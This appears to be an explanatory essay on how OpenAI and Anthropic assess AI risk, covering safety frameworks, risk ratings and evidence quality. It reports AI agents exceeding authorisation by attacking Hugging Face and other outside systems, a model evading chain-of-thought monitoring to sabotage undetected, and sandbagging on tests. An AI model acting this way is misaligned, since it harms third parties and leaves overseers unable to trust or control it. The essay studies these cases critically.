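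OpenAI's 2025 framework might have required more. It requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it still described an update as a future step. Meanwhile, it continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. Whether this broke the rule depends on whether a level that OpenAI "cannot rule out" counts as reached. Anthropic had answered that question for its own thresholds in an earlier policy, but OpenAI's framework says only that work on safeguards starts when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold.

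### What a "low" risk rests on

The same companies also estimate how likely harms are. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that AI models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). One reason was that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests.

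Ratings like this cannot come from capability tests alone, since they concern what models will do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its judgement about misalignment from several claims:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is likely to do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
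- If it did exist, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

For the third claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, the way it trained these ones, direct tests of their behaviour, and experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly. Some of these arguments are weak by themselves; the experiments, for example, support only "somewhat unlikely". Together the arguments can support "very unlikely", but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. One possible shared reason, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If so, both the direct tests and the good record of earlier models would be less reassuring.

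Readers also have to guess how low "low" is. As an illustration, suppose the words in the last two claims had the meanings that US intelligence analysts give them. "Very unlikely" would be 5 to 20 per cent. If "somewhat likely" meant 55 to 80 per cent, the safeguards would fail in 20 to 45 per cent of cases:

lowest: 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

highest: 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09

Few people would call a 1 to 9 per cent chance of catastrophe low. Anthropic presumably means something much smaller, and its first claim, about covert abilities, would reduce the figure. But the calculation shows why a risk rating needs at least a rough number.

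### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

This was evidence of propensity as well as capability, because the agents went well beyond what anyone had authorised. OpenAI then used the hardest tasks from the same test to check whether other models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned work. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56 per cent of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. By these measures, Astra was more capable of attacking than Sol but less inclined to do so without permission.

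A model that makes no attempts in testing may still have some propensity to misbehave. If it misbehaved 3 per cent of the time, it would get through 100 tests without an attempt about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). OpenAI had also trained Astra to respect security restrictions and modelled this test on a known incident, so the result is weaker evidence about situations nobody has thought of.

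Developers may disagree about whether such an incident shows propensity. After Anthropic's models attacked outside organisations, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says it later retreated from the letter, in a list of complaints that Zvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A misconfigured test explains how a model had the opportunity to attack, but not why it did so. A model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise has a different fault from one that knows the company is real and attacks anyway, and only the second is much evidence of a harmful goal.

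None of this gives a probability of takeover. Seven hundred agents working together are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. The public hears about test runs that go wrong but not how many go right, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a rate. Learning how a test works is also a much narrower aim than gaining lasting control over people. The sceptic in the earlier example gave propensity a 30 per cent chance. Even if the incidents persuaded him to double that, his estimate of takeover would rise only from 0.12 to 0.24 per cent, because he would still doubt that AI could take control, get the opportunity and avoid being stopped.

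### Can the tests be trusted, and the testers?

Critics can object that capability tests exaggerate the danger. Making a biological weapon takes equipment, materials and practical skill, which a test of knowledge does not measure. Anthropic conceded much of this in February 2026. By then its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous.

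The tests can also miss a danger because a model sandbags (deliberately underperforms) or because testers do not find the best way to use it. Monitoring may not catch what the tests miss. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

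The developers also judge their own products. At OpenAI, an internal group advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The company's leaders can reject that advice, although a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another officer normally decide. Anthropic must get an outside review only in certain cases, such as when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information.

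One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for progress to double in speed, plausibly because of AI. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was close to that but very uncertain, so whether the threshold has been crossed depends heavily on who decides and who has to prove what. Outside scrutiny does not always change the conclusion, though. Zvi reports that METR questioned the method behind a risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

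Companies can also change their rules. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Since February 2026 it has committed to delay only in some circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may be true, but the change means the strictest safeguards now depend partly on what competitors do, not just on what a model can do.

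### Acting before the evidence is complete

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by experts from many countries under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out not to work, but governments that wait for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. Anthropic's laboratory trial illustrates the second danger. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, and a government that insisted on complete evidence would be regulating older models.

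This is a good argument for precautions that impose little burden or are easy to reverse. ASL-3 was both, since Anthropic could manage the burden and could have removed the protections if further tests had shown that Opus 4 did not need them. The argument is weaker for stopping development, which imposes a far greater burden and so, by the rule that compares burdens with probabilities, needs a higher chance of harm to justify it. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would also persuade governments and other companies to act. Uncertainty had been enough reason for it to protect its own models, but it admitted that the same uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

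OpenAI has since moved further towards requiring evidence of safety at every stage. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's propensities, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and it now thinks that frontier models should train without live internet access. It acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases.

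OpenAI has also proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. For the first threshold, they would have to show that people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. OpenAI says Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it.
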